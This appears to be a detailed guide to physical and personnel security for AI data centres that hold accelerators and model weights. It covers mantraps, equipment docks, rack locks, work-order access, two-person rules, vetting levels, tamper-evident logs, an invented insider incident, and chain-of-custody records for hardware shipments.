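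Telling people not to prop doors open won't solve the problem if the entrance is too small. The U.S. Department of Defense's *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an older edition of its criteria, warned that security controls slow people down, so designers have to plan for extra entry points from the start. Operators can also stagger shifts. Better still, they can wall off unfinished halls and give construction workers their own entrance with faster, simpler checks, as long as no accelerators are in that part of the building. Before equipment arrives, security staff search the finished hall and start using its mantraps.

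Faster doors help in the outer layers. The manufacturer Boon Edam says its revolving door can admit 18 people a minute in each direction, so four of them could admit the 1,500 workers in about 21 minutes. A biometric check would probably lower that rate. Boon Edam's *Prevent Unauthorized Entry* recommends enclosed portals for sensitive areas with little traffic and revolving doors where many people need to pass. A revolving door at the building entrance and a slower mantrap at the hall would follow that advice.

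### A separate entrance for racks and pallets

An AI rack can weigh more than a tonne, so it does not belong in a booth that checks by weight or shape whether one person is inside. Often it would not fit anyway. A revolving door from Boon Edam (2023) has an opening of 725 millimetres, while a common European pallet is 800 millimetres wide. If the site has no other route, staff will open both doors of the mantrap to get the equipment in, and the mantrap will not control access during the delivery.

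Equipment therefore needs its own entrance, built on the same principle at a larger scale. The receiving room has an outer door to the lorry and an inner door towards the halls, and the two are never open at the same time. The U.S. Department of Defense uses a similar arrangement for vehicles, with interlocking gates around a holding area called a sally port. Because the SL5 draft makes no exception for equipment, an equipment door into a Red Zone would need a vestibule large enough for a rack and the people moving it.

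The equipment entrance is harder to guard than a mantrap because of its size. Several people can pass through a wide door beside a pallet, and a crate can hide things that no occupancy sensor would detect. Wong reports that Google must approve each truck before it enters the dock, keeps the dock room physically isolated from the rest of the data centre, and requires a guard to be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves.

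A sound procedure keeps the delivery crew on the outer side. After they unload and leave, the guard closes the outer door and checks that the room contains only the expected goods and staff. Employees whoventured in through their own mantrap open the inner door and take the pallet only after this check. Outgoing goods follow the reverse order. The guard also needs an approved list of what may leave, because an insider could steal much more with a trolley than in a coat pocket.

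*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries jointly monitor the points where AI chips enter and leave data centres, to prevent theft. According to the paper, existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if the countries could monitor them together. That seems plausible for whole racks, but a camera at the dock would not reveal a single accelerator in a mislabelled box, so guards would still have to open boxes.

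### From the hall door to the rack

After the technician passes through the mantrap, the hall door checks that the badge is valid for that hall, and the cage door checks that it is valid for that group of racks. Neither door controls what the technician does inside. Anyone in an open aisle can reach dozens of machines, though perhaps only one needs repair.

The rack door is the last place where the operator can limit who reaches the accelerators. It is also a common weak point, according to *Elevating Data Center Security*, a 2019 article about electronic locks in the trade magazine Security Today. Some racks lack proper locks, and some older sites leave the racks open to everyone in the cage.

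A shared key is the cheapest solution. It keeps out passers-by, but if one key opens fifty racks, nobody can tell afterwards who opened which. A former employee may have a copy, and if one key is lost, the operator has to change all fifty locks.

An electronic lock links each opening to a badge, a PIN or a fingerprint, and the operator can withdraw one person's access without touching the lock. Security Today describes a version that stores the technician's fingerprint on the card itself, so the card reader can compare it with the technician's finger. These locks still identify only the person who unlocked the door. A colleague may then reach inside, or the technician may leave the door ajar for the next shift.

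Door sensors show when a door opens and how long it stays open. Security Today gives the example of a door left open for several hours during a 30-minute job. The cause may be a difficult repair or a forgotten latch, but somebody should check. A camera can show who was at the rack and what they carried away, but the door often hides what their hands were doing. The lock, sensor and camera are most useful when they share an accurate clock, so that a supervisor can match the badge record, the door opening and the footage.

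A lock on a rack's front door gives little protection if the rear door has none. If installers have removed the side panels between neighbouring racks, one unlocked door gives access to the whole row.

Liquid cooling makes it harder to keep rack doors closed. Hoses and manifolds run into the rack, usually at the back, and technicians need to inspect the joints for leaks. Some racks have a heat exchanger built into the rear door, so opening the door interrupts the cooling. If coolant is dripping near live electrical parts, technicians will not want to wait for a second approval. Liquid-cooled racks therefore need an emergency way to open them, such as a mechanical key in a sealed box, and a broken seal should trigger an immediate check.

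Frequent repairs add to the problem because staff get used to seeing open rack doors. If 5 per cent of 20,000 accelerators needed hands-on attention in a year, technicians would open almost three racks a day, before counting work on cables, power supplies and pumps. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a plan for adding tamper evidence to existing data centres that would begin with a study of how much maintenance the machines need. The next step would be to look for ways to reduce that maintenance, or to structure access so that a repair cannot disguise tampering. This is still a research proposal, and the work might take 2 to 10 person-years. Meanwhile, an operator can batch routine repairs and lock every door at the end of each visit.

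### Ports, and how Google hardens its machines

Technicians have to be able to open locked racks, which puts them within reach of the machines. Google (2024) uses the term "physical-to-logical space" for the stretch from arm's length in front of a machine to the software running on it. In some of its threat scenarios, Google assumes that an attacker already has legitimate access to the data centre floor.

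Google's first measure is to reduce the number of places where someone could plug in a device. Conventional servers often have exposed USB and network ports, through which a visitor could connect a storage device or introduce malware. Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks the remaining ones in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. It also encrypts stored data, monitors storage media for tampering and, where the hardware supports it, uses attestation to keep unauthorised devices out of service. In some cases it adds secure rack enclosures, which put a physical barrier in front of the machines and can trigger an alarm.

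Technicians traditionally diagnose a dead server by plugging in a screen and keyboard. Removing the ports makes them rely more on the baseboard management controller, which makes the controller a more valuable target. Google's practice of also locking down management controllers is therefore an important part of the scheme. Port hardening does not protect the connectors inside the case, which the machine needs to work.

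Google relies on detection for those. Software on the machines reports logins, newly inserted devices and alarms from tamper sensors. Google combines these signals because any one of them may have a harmless cause. A rack-door alarm together with a signal that someone has opened a machine's case might count as a high-risk event. The affected workloads can then stop sensitive services and wipe sensitive data, the network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines.

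Google claims that with these measures an attacker who reaches a machine still cannot extract data or move to other systems. It offers no test results to support this, and the protection depends on the sensors noticing the attacker in time. The automatic response also suits ordinary cloud services better than AI training, where losing one rack may halt the whole job. A legitimate repair produces the same pair of signals as an attack. Operators of training clusters would therefore have to move work off the rack before a repair and tell the detection system to expect the technician, or they would soon be tempted to switch off the automatic response.

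### Fire, power cuts and tailgating

Everyone must be able to get out, even if this lets someone in. The Department of Defense allows exit readers as a matter of procedure, but they must never stop a person from leaving. NPSA advises that escape routes should not rely on the access control system.

For mantraps in the United States, the rules have been unclear. The International Building Code and International Fire Code, which local authorities adopt as models, did not cover them outside prisons and similar places, so local officials judged each one separately. iDigHardware (2026) reports that the 2027 editions will permit them on escape routes under certain conditions:

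- In factory, storage and some other buildings, the room behind the mantrap must have an occupant load below 50. In business premises the limit is 10.
- Nobody may have to pass through more than one mantrap on the way out.
- Each door needs an override switch on the side from which people leave. It must cut power to the locks directly, without relying on other electronics, and keep them unlocked for at least 30 seconds.
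- A fire alarm or a power failure must switch off the interlock.

These rules take effect only where a local authority adopts them, but a designer can already cite them when asking for approval. A similar proposal for another widely used code, NFPA 101, failed.

The occupancy limits could cause problems for large data halls because codes generally calculate occupant load from floor area. A big hall classed as business premises could exceed ten people on paper even if only three work there. It would then need separate emergency exits that open directly and sound an alarm. But the SL5 draft calls for vestibules at all exit points, which literally includes emergency exits, although its explanatory text mentions only entry points. The sensible reading is that a one-way emergency door needs an alarm and a guard's response, not a mantrap, and the Task Force should clarify this in the next version.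 Nested Red Zones raise a similar problem, since people leaving the inner zone might have to pass through two mantraps.

The first sign of an escape problem is often a small mechanical fault. If one door of a mantrap doesn't close fully, the other may stay locked, and people complain that neither reader works. Staff should treat this as a safety fault rather than a nuisance, and should confirm during each fire-alarm test that every door releases.

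In a power cut, a fail-safe lock opens, so anyone outside can come in. A fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside, and with an ordinary handle on the inside to let people out, it suits most hall doors. Mantraps under the 2027 rules need fail-safe locks, so they also need a backup battery and someone to guard them when it runs out. Boon Edam offers a 15-minute battery with one of its revolving doors, so a guard would have to reach that door within 15 minutes of a power cut.

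If a group of doors stops reporting at the same time, the doors may have lost power or only their network connection. Many controllers continue to admit people during a network failure, using a list stored in their own memory, which may still include someone whose access ended that morning. NPSA recommends cutting the power during acceptance tests to see how the system responds. It also recommends testing every door, because one correctly configured door is little evidence that the others are configured correctly.

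Tailgating often leaves a mismatch in the records, such as when someone badges out of a hall without having badged in, or tries to badge in again without having badged out. Anti-passback, a setting that refuses a badge a second entry until it has been used to exit, detects these cases. It cannot detect a follower who never uses a badge, so NPSA recommends combining it with measures against tailgating at the door. An automatic system also cannot, by itself, stop an authorised person from deliberately helping someone in.

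Door-open alarms can detect what the badge records don't show, but only if somebody responds. NPSA warns that operators learn to ignore alarms that go off regularly. A supervisor can spot this in the alarm history, which will show operators clearing each alert within a second or two and sending nobody to look. The remedy is to repair the faulty doors and widen the overcrowded entrances, then test the response by holding a door open unannounced and timing how long a guard takes to arrive.

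## Granting access to a rack and logging its use

Doors and locks enforce a list of permissions, so they protect accelerators only if somebody keeps that list short and current. These lists tend to grow, as when a technician gets access to a hall for one project, keeps it after the project ends, and then gets access to a second hall for the next one. People rarely report having too much access because it doesn't stop them from working.

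The remedy is least privilege. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, applies it to processes and devices as well as people in its *Data Center Security Principles* (2026). Agreeing on the principle is easier than turning it into a procedure. The most reliable procedure ties access to a job instead of a person.

### Access by work order

AWS's *Data Center Controls* describes how Amazon's cloud division grants access to its data centres. Employees who need to enter one apply with a business justification, name the layer of the building they need and ask for a limited time. Authorised staff review the request, and AWS's *Perimeter Layer* lists an "area access manager" among them. The permission ends when the time runs out. It also ends automatically when the company's HR system records that the employee has left.

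These are a company's descriptions of its own practice, without figures on how well it works. The steps are sensible, though, and an operator can extend them from a layer of the building to a single rack:

1. Define the roles. Being an accelerator technician or a cooling engineer makes a person eligible for certain jobs but opens no doors by itself.
2. Write a work order that names the rack, the task, the hours and the people, and links to the fault alert or maintenance plan behind it.
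3. Have somebody who will not do the work approve the order, after checking that the rack needs it and that the people named hold the right role.
4. Load the permission into the locks, so that the hall, cage and rack admit those people during those hours only.
5. End the permission automatically when the technicians close the order or the time runs out, whichever comes first.
6. Review whatever standing access remains. Guards and shift supervisors need some, but a manager should have to justify each case regularly or remove it.

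The most important part of a work order is its link to a fault. If technicians can write orders for any rack they like, the procedure documents access but does little to protect the racks.

A person's access should end as soon as they are dismissed or their background check lapses. Microsoft connects its background-check records to its data-centre access system, so an employee whose check expires loses access until a new one is complete. Microsoft also audits data-centre access every quarter.

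Software teams already work in a similar way. Microsoft gives its engineers no standing access to customer content and grants temporary privileges when a task requires them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting research ideas (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), includes this "just-in-time" access in the third of its five security levels and above.

### How much access the work needs

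Suppose a site has 1,000 racks and 40 technicians, each of whom may open any rack at any time. Multiplying people by racks by hours gives the amount of access the site has granted:

40 people × 1,000 racks × 24 hours = 960,000 person-rack-hours a day

Now suppose the site has 50 repairs a day, and each takes two people two hours at one rack:

50 jobs × 2 people × 1 rack × 2 hours = 200 person-rack-hours a day

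The technicians therefore have 4,800 times as much access as they need. An operator can remove most of the excess with ordinary badge-system settings, before it has a work-order system. Limiting each technician to an eight-hour shift cuts the total to 320,000, and also limiting each to one hall of 100 racks cuts it to 32,000, a reduction of about 97 per cent overall.

Work orders remove nearly all of the remaining access, so the time windows do not need to be tight. Four-hour windows for two-hour jobs would still allow only 400 person-rack-hours, and would avoid frequent requests for extensions.

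These figures measure exposure, which is different from risk. The 960,000 hours include time when technicians are asleep at home, while the remaining 200 are hours when someone is working on an open machine. A malicious technician would probably use a legitimate repair as cover. Sending one person to each job instead of two would halve the exposure to 100 hours, but a technician working alone is more dangerous. The measure is useful for finding access that nobody needs, but not for judging whether the remaining access is safe.

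### Two people at the rack

Two-person integrity addresses the danger that remains during a repair. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times. The second person has to understand the work, because a guard who can't tell an accelerator from a power supply can confirm that the technician stayed at the rack but not that the technician did the right thing there.

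In the example above, the second person adds 50 × 2 = 100 hours of work a day, or 12.5 eight-hour shifts. If an employee works 220 days a year, covering those shifts every day takes 12.5 × 365 ÷ 220, or about 21 extra people. An operator can reduce the extra work by grouping repairs into one visit, or by applying the rule only where somebody could reach weights, keys or loose accelerators.

Two people who collude can defeat a two-person rule. The usual countermeasure is rotation, which NIST recommends in guidance that the SL5 draft reproduces. How much rotation helps depends on what the colluding pair want. Forty technicians form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 possible pairs. If a computer picks a random pair for each of the 50 daily jobs, two particular technicians will work together about once every 16 days, which is often enough if they would steal any accelerator they could reach.

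A pair who need one particular rack would wait much longer. Each rack needs a repair every 20 days on average, so the two would be sent there together about once in 780 × 20 = 15,600 days, or roughly 43 years. They could shorten the wait by causing faults in that rack, so supervisors should investigate repeated faults in the same rack. The computer should also pick the pair only after the work order exists. Otherwise a technician could wait for a shift with the right partner and then report a fault.

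Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add mandatory holidays at their fourth level, alongside duty rotation and two-person access for the most sensitive material. Someone who has to tamper with a machine or a record every week can't easily do so while on holiday, and a replacement may notice the tampering.

### Separate duties and emergencies

No one person should be able to request access, approve it, change the lock settings and review the log. Anyone who controls all four can enter a hall and remove the evidence. The IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) is a useful model because it protects a small, extremely valuable secret, the master key that secures the internet's domain name system. It divides responsibilities among the human resources department, the security team and a physical access control manager.

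If a night shift is too small to divide the duties, a remote control room can approve requests and review the log for several sites. Covering one approver's desk round the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees, so sharing the desk between sites saves a lot of money.

Emergencies such as coolant leaks need an exception. NIST advises organisations to consider the danger of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a controls-only version of SP 800-53, lists an "audited override" among its access controls. At a data centre, this could work as follows:

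- A guard in the control room releases the affected racks for a short time, such as 30 minutes, and the system immediately alerts the security manager.
- A second person joins the technician as soon as possible.
- Before the shift ends, somebody writes the missing work order, and people who did not attend the emergency inspect every rack that it opened.

Mechanical keys leave no record in the lock, so they need similar care. Microsoft keeps its keys in an electronic cabinet that a security officer has to open with a badge and a PIN.

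A guard and a technician working together could invent an emergency, and a technician alone could cause one. Supervisors should therefore count overrides by person and by rack. The Aerospace Corporation's *PE-6(4)*, guidance on protecting spacecraft during testing, is stricter and requires the test to stop for an immediate inspection if anyone opens a door without a matching work order. Stopping a large training run each time would be very expensive. An operator could instead take the opened rack out of service when spare capacity allows, or inspect it at the next planned pause.

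### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

All of these controls rely on most staff being honest, and vetting is supposed to make that a reasonable assumption. Microsoft describes a typical private check, which covers up to seven years of criminal history, the highest academic qualification, five years of employment and several government sanctions lists. This can catch a fraudster with a criminal record or a candidate who invented a degree, but an intelligence officer with a carefully prepared background would probably pass.

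The SL5 draft goes further, with five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5). The company assigns a level to every position according to that position's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure, and reviews the assignment every year.

| Level | How the company checks the holder | What the holder agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | A standard non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
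| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, as at SenL-1 | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Checks between those of SenL-2 and SenL-4 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with referees | Dual authorisation; giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Interviews; intensive monitoring of work on protected systems; new checks every 13 months | Special rules for custodians of weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

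Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

The interval between checks falls from 18 months at the lowest level to 13 at the highest, SenL-5. Microsoft generally requires a new check at least every two years, according to its *Personnel management overview*. If someone's circumstances change at a random moment, the next scheduled check comes half an interval later on average, which is 6.5 months at SenL-5 and 12 months at Microsoft. Either delay gives a bribed technician plenty of time. The draft also calls for a new check whenever monitoring turns up something worrying, and this is likely to matter more than the exact interval.

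Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, must be escorted continuously by a SenL-5 holder, who logs all activities. The rule makes sense for a hall of accelerators, but Red Zones can also include researchers' offices. Read literally, the draft would require a SenL-4 researcher to have an escort at their own desk. A company could avoid this by giving hundreds of people SenL-5, but that would defeat the purpose of having a highest level. It would be better to apply the SenL-5 rule only to Weight Enclaves and equipment rooms, and let staff with lower levels enter the offices unescorted.

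Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies might not achieve some measures at their top two levels without government help. Those levels include vetting to government standards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch.

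The case against relying on vetting alone is convincing, but there is little evidence on which staff controls work best. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study specialised in insider threats.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that AI companies develop internal clearance systems and that the US government's AI Security Center give them usable intelligence about insider threats. This could help companies guard against people and methods that a government already knows about, but it would do less to guard against an employee who passes every check and later gets into debt.

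Behaviour at work is further evidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* counts security violations as relevant even if nobody has established bad intent. A technician who repeatedly stays in the hall after their partner has left may only be impatient, but a supervisor should know about it. NIST also notes that some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues. Many disgruntled people never steal anything, so a supervisor should talk to the person before anyone starts an investigation.

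### Contractors and colocation staff

Contractors do much of the work on power, cooling and new equipment, and their access is harder to manage. The data centre's HR system doesn't record when a contractor's employee resigns, so an automatic link to that system will not cancel the badge. Contractor permissions should therefore last for days instead of months, and the contract should require immediate notice when somebody leaves.

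At AWS, an approved employee has to apply for access on a third party's behalf and give a business justification, so somebody inside the company is accountable for the visit. Visitors show identification on arrival, and authorised staff escort them. Microsoft gives escorted visitors a sticky badge that expires within 24 hours, and counts its temporary badges at the start and end of each shift.

Microsoft requires its suppliers to screen their staff before sending them to its buildings. This is practical, but a supplier that is short of electricians has a motive to skip a check. An operator should ask for evidence that a random sample of the people who turn up were screened.

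*Technologies and strategies to reduce risk* (2023), by the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, calls vendors, staff and visitors who misbehave "the trusted threat". It reports that background checks, variable access and escorts are usually effective. The report drew partly on a 2017 survey of operators, so this finding reflects their experience with ordinary data centres. It is little evidence of how well these measures work against a contractor who works for a foreign state.

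An escort has to watch the work. One person can't follow five electricians spread along an aisle, and an escort who is answering email slows the visit without making it more secure. A Red Zone also requires two authorised people, so a vendor working alone would need two SenL-5 holders as escorts, and a two-hour visit would take four hours of their combined time.

Access rules should also cover what visitors carry. Microsoft requires data-centre management to approve maintenance equipment. It generally bans visitors from using personal phones and laptops. It makes an exception for colocation areas, but nobody there may take photographs or plug a phone into a device. A tenant with valuable model weights should ask for a full ban on personal phones and laptops in its own room.

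In a colocation building, the landlord's guards, cleaners and engineers are outsiders from the tenant's point of view, even if they have worked there for ten years. The landlord also usually runs the badge system, and whoever runs it can issue a badge. The tenant should therefore:

- control its own room and rack locks, and keep the logs where the landlord can't edit them;
- require a tenant work order and a tenant escort for every planned visit by the landlord's staff;
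- obtain a current list of the people who might enter, with evidence of their checks;
- allow the landlord to enter in an emergency, provided that the control room tells the tenant immediately and the tenant inspects the room afterwards.

This may require the tenant to keep its own staff on site day and night. The expense is hard to justify for a few ordinary racks, but it adds little to the cost of a room holding hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of accelerators.

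### What to put in the log

A door log alone can't show which machine somebody touched. NIST's *Monitoring Physical Access to Systems* recommends additional monitoring where equipment is concentrated, such as server rooms and media stores. In an AI data centre, that should include every rack. A useful entry has six fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Person | The badge number of whoever opened the door, with a separate entry for each companion or escort |
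| Door or rack | A unique identifier, including which side of the rack |
| Time | When the event happened, and when the central log received it |
| Work order | The order that allowed the access, or an explicit "none" |
| Result | Admitted, refused, forced open, held open or closed |
| Reviewer | Who checked the entry, when, and what they decided |

The log should include refused access attempts, because they may show somebody trying doors. It should also name anyone accompanying the person granted access, because nobody can check two-person integrity afterwards if only one name appears.

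The times are useful only if the clocks agree. A clock that drifts by two seconds a day will be a minute out after a month, enough to reverse the apparent order of two people entering a room. All devices should take their time from a common source, with a backup, and store it in Coordinated Universal Time so that summer time can't shift the entries by an hour. If a door controller loses its network connection, its entries arrive late, and the gap between the recorded time and the time of receipt shows how long it was offline.

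The log should be append-only, so that the system can add entries but not change or delete them. If a guard enters the wrong work order, the correction is a new entry that refers to the old one, and the review is also a new entry. SP 800-53 includes several ways to enforce this, such as write-once media and storage on a separate physical system. People whose movements are in the log should not administer that system.

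Hash chaining makes later changes visible. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different fingerprint. The system calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

hash of entry 500 = H(entry 500, hash of entry 499)

If someone later changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. But an attacker with full control of the log could recalculate the rest of the chain. To prevent this, the system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the operator's control, such as a customer or an auditor. If it does so every hour, the attacker can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection.

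An intact chain proves that nobody has changed the record since the last fingerprint was sent off site, but the entries may have been false when they were made. If Omar lends Dana his badge, the log will permanently show that Omar entered. If somebody disconnects a rack sensor, the log won't record the door opening. Regular "still working" messages from each sensor would reveal the disconnection, but not a magnet holding the switch closed. Investigators therefore need several records that one person can't easily falsify together.

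### An incident with four records

NIST's *Correlation with Physical Monitoring* recommends comparing system records with physical access records to find suspicious activity. The following invented case shows how that might work. Dana and Omar have a work order to replace an accelerator overnight, and the next morning a reviewer finds these entries:

- The work order allows both of them to open rack C-14 between 02:00 and 04:00. Dana closed it as complete at 03:20.
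- The badge log shows that both had entered the hall by 02:07. Omar left at 02:41 and Dana at 03:22.
- The rack sensors show C-14 open from 02:12 to 02:58, then the neighbouring rack, C-15, open from 03:03 to 03:11. The electronic lock on C-15 recorded no badge.
- The server management log shows a machine in C-14 switched off from 02:15 to 02:55, as expected. It also shows an accelerator in C-15 disappearing at 04:05 and an accelerator appearing in the same slot at 04:09.

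The last entry looks strange because nobody was in the hall at 04:05. The reviewer should check the clocks before considering a remote attack. If the management controller in C-15 is exactly one hour fast, the corrected times are 03:05 and 03:09, both while the rack was open.

The correction removes one contradiction and makes the rest more serious. According to the badge log, Dana was alone for 41 minutes. During that time somebody removed an accelerator from a rack that the work order did not cover, then either reinstalled it or installed a different one. The door opened without a badge, so somebody used a mechanical key or the latch had not closed properly.

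One plausible innocent explanation is that the work order named the wrong rack and Dana realised this after finishing at C-14. The original fault alert would show which rack had the problem. The key cabinet's records would show whether anyone took a key, and the parts store's records might show that Omar left to fetch a replacement. But Dana might instead have swapped in an altered accelerator, or taken a good one and left a broken one in its place. The operator should take C-15 out of service, save copies of the logs and camera footage, and interview Dana and Omar separately. Other staff should then compare the accelerator's serial number with its custody record and inspect the machine.

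The system should have reacted at 02:41, whatever the explanation. AWS requires people to badge out of server rooms as well as in, which gives the access system a running count of the people inside. An alarm triggered when the count fell to one would have brought a guard to the hall more than 20 minutes before C-15 opened. AWS correlates its physical and digital records "on an as-needed basis", which is adequate for investigating an incident, but preventing one requires running the most important comparisons continuously.

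### Keeping alerts manageable

Running every possible comparison all the time would overwhelm the reviewers with alerts. Suppose a site has 400 door events a day and each alert takes 15 minutes to check. If 2 per cent of events trigger a false alert, the checks take two hours a day. At 20 per cent they take 20 hours, and reviewers will start closing alerts unread.

TAMU-CC's *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access*, a policy from a Texas university, lists four suspicious patterns: access outside normal hours, repeated access to unusual areas, unusually long visits and access out of sequence. At a data centre that repairs machines all night, a rule about normal hours would constantly flag routine visits. Checking each visit against the work orders works better, because it flags only visits that no order covers, whatever the hour.

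Staff should respond at once to alerts that a rack has been opened without a work order, that a person is alone where the rules require two, or that a sensor has stopped reporting. Long visits and mismatched times can wait for a daily review. TAMU-CC reviews its access logs quarterly and after incidents. A quarterly review alone could leave a stolen accelerator unnoticed for three months, so that schedule suits the list of permissions better than the log.

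### How long to keep records, and what not to collect

Altered hardware may go unnoticed for years. The Aerospace Corporation recommends keeping footage from spacecraft tests for the whole mission, because tampering may be discovered only after launch. For the same reason, the operator should keep its record of who opened a rack for at least as long as the accelerators in it are in service. The log needs little storage. Even at 10,000 entries a day of one kilobyte each, it grows by less than four gigabytes a year.

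Video takes far more space. A camera recording at 4 megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, so 200 cameras would fill nearly 800 terabytes in 90 days. An operator can delete most footage after a few months and keep the clips that show open racks or relate to unresolved alerts.

Privacy is another reason to limit access logging. A complete access log shows when people arrive, how long their breaks are and whom they work with. SP 800-53 includes a control for limiting personal information in audit records, and NIST recommends involving lawyers in any monitoring programme that uses personnel files. The log needs to record that a fingerprint or iris matched, but it doesn't need to contain the biometric template.

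Some places legally require these limits. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether monitoring is feasible in Illinois and California. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to explain in writing why it collects a fingerprint, an iris scan or face geometry and how long it will keep the data, and to obtain a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data, and individuals can sue over violations. An Illinois data centre should therefore complete the paperwork for everyone, including contractors, before enrolling them at a mantrap, and prepare another secure way in for people who refuse.

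California's privacy law, which voters strengthened in 2020 (the CPRA), gives employees rights over their personal data, including the right to know what their employer collects. Another state law (the ICRAA) regulates background reports on a person's character and reputation, and can apply to the referee interviews that the SL5 draft requires for its top two levels. Neither law rules out vetting or access logs, but a company can't simply copy a government clearance programme. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in other countries to an equivalent standard.

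A duty to delete personal data can conflict with an append-only log, because removing a name from an old entry breaks the hash chain. The operator can avoid this by putting only a random staff number in the log and keeping the matching names in a separate register. Deleting a name from the register leaves the chain intact, but nobody can later tell from these records who opened the rack. The operator should therefore decide with its lawyers how long it can justify keeping the names before it collects any data.

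## Buying, shipping and receiving accelerators

The operator should open the custody record when it places the order. Waiting until the accelerators reach the data centre's loading dock is too late, because by then they have been through a chip factory, an assembly plant, probably a warehouse and at least one lorry, and nobody can reconstruct that journey from the box. At first the record holds only the order number, model and quantity, and the manufacturer adds serial numbers as it builds the machines.

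### What the custody record contains

Each entry in the chain-of-custody record describes one handover or change of state. It needs the component's serial number and device identity key, the serial number of its parent (the larger unit that contains it), the holder, place and time, the seal number, the condition, and the signatures of the people who handed over and received the component.

The identity key is needed because anyone can print a serial number on a label. Each piece of hardware has its own key, a pair of numbers whose private half stays inside the chip. The custody record stores a fingerprint of the public half, so the operator can later test whether a machine is the one in the record.

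The entries below follow an invented server tray, a flat chassis that slides into a rack. Its serial number is TR-2041 and the fingerprint of its identity key begins 7c3a 91e0. The table omits these two fields because they are the same in every entry. A real record would also name the people involved.

| Time (UTC) and place | Released by → received by | Parent | Seal | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
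| 3 March, 09:10, factory packing room | Test engineer → shipping clerk | Crate K-88 | 550871, new | Passed final test |
| 4 March, 07:30, factory dock | Shipping clerk → lorry driver | Crate K-88 | 550871, intact | Crate undamaged |
| 6 March, 15:45, data-centre dock | Lorry driver → receiving clerk | Crate K-88 | 550871, intact | One corner of the crate dented |
| 6 March, 16:20, quarantine room | Receiving clerk → storekeeper | Crate K-88 | 550871, intact | Unopened |
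| 9 March, 10:05, inspection bench | Storekeeper → inspector | None | 550871, cut by inspector | Tray undamaged |
| 9 March, 14:40, quarantine room | Inspector → storekeeper | None | 902114, new | Passed inspection and attestation |
| 11 March, 13:30, data hall | Storekeeper → technician | Rack B-07 | 902114, cut by technician | Installed and working |

The driver signs for the sealed crate, not the tray, because the driver can't see inside. The signature still makes one person responsible for the 56 hours between the two docks. If the carrier moved the crate to another lorry on the first night, the custody record should have another row for the transfer. If that row is missing but the tracking data shows a five-hour stop, a reviewer should ask the carrier about it.

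Each accelerator on the tray has its own record, with TR-2041 as its parent. If the factory ships complete, sealed racks, the parent field reduces paperwork by letting staff sign for each rack instead of every accelerator in it. Suppose an operator buys 20,000 accelerators, mounted 72 to a rack, and every rack changes hands five times on the way. Signing for each accelerator would take 100,000 entries (20,000 × 5), while signing for the 278 racks would take 1,390. Once a seal is broken, staff have to check the parts in that rack individually.

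The manufacturer should send a digitally signed list of serial numbers and key fingerprints directly to the operator before the goods leave. A paper list inside the crate is poor evidence, since anyone who swaps the tray can swap the list too.

### Terms to agree before ordering

A factory is unlikely to record seal numbers and key fingerprints for a customer unless the contract requires it. The main US guidance on such terms is NIST's SP 800-161, which covers supply-chain risks. For most supply-chain controls, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds only a sentence or two pointing to SP 800-161, so a buyer needs both documents.

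The buyer first needs an inventory of its suppliers. SP 800-161 requires it to record, for each direct supplier, the contract identifier, what the supplier provides, which system uses it, and how critical it is. This inventory covers only the companies the buyer pays, not their suppliers. For example, the firm that assembles a rack may buy its power boards from one company and hire another to arrange transport, which may in turn hire a third to drive the lorry.

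To reach those companies, the main contractor has to pass its duties on to its subcontractors, a practice known in procurement as "flow-down". Thiergart and colleagues say the buyer should look as far as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. For custody, the most important duties to pass on are using numbered seals, signing at every handover, reporting losses immediately, and getting the buyer's written consent before giving the load to another carrier.

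The contract should also specify the security features of the accelerator itself. The SL5 draft lists six:

- a root of trust, meaning a protected part of the chip that holds its identity key;
- memory that the accelerator can close to the host computer;
- encrypted links between accelerators;
- checks that only authorised code runs;
- attestation;
- tamper protection.

Manufacturers have to design these features in before tapeout, when they send the finished chip design to the factory, and developing them takes years. A company that buys a large share of a manufacturer's output can ask for changes to the next generation. Smaller buyers have to choose among existing products, so they should ask which of the six features a product has and accept delivery only if those features work correctly.

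WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing for developers of US data centres, recommends contract terms that require suppliers to disclose their ownership and the origin of their equipment. The terms should also require suppliers to provide bills of materials (lists of the parts in each product) and authenticated updates, and to report vulnerabilities and incidents. The buyer should keep the right to audit, test, substitute and terminate. The recommendations are aimed at foreign interference and pay particular attention to power, cooling and control systems, but the terms suit accelerators just as well.

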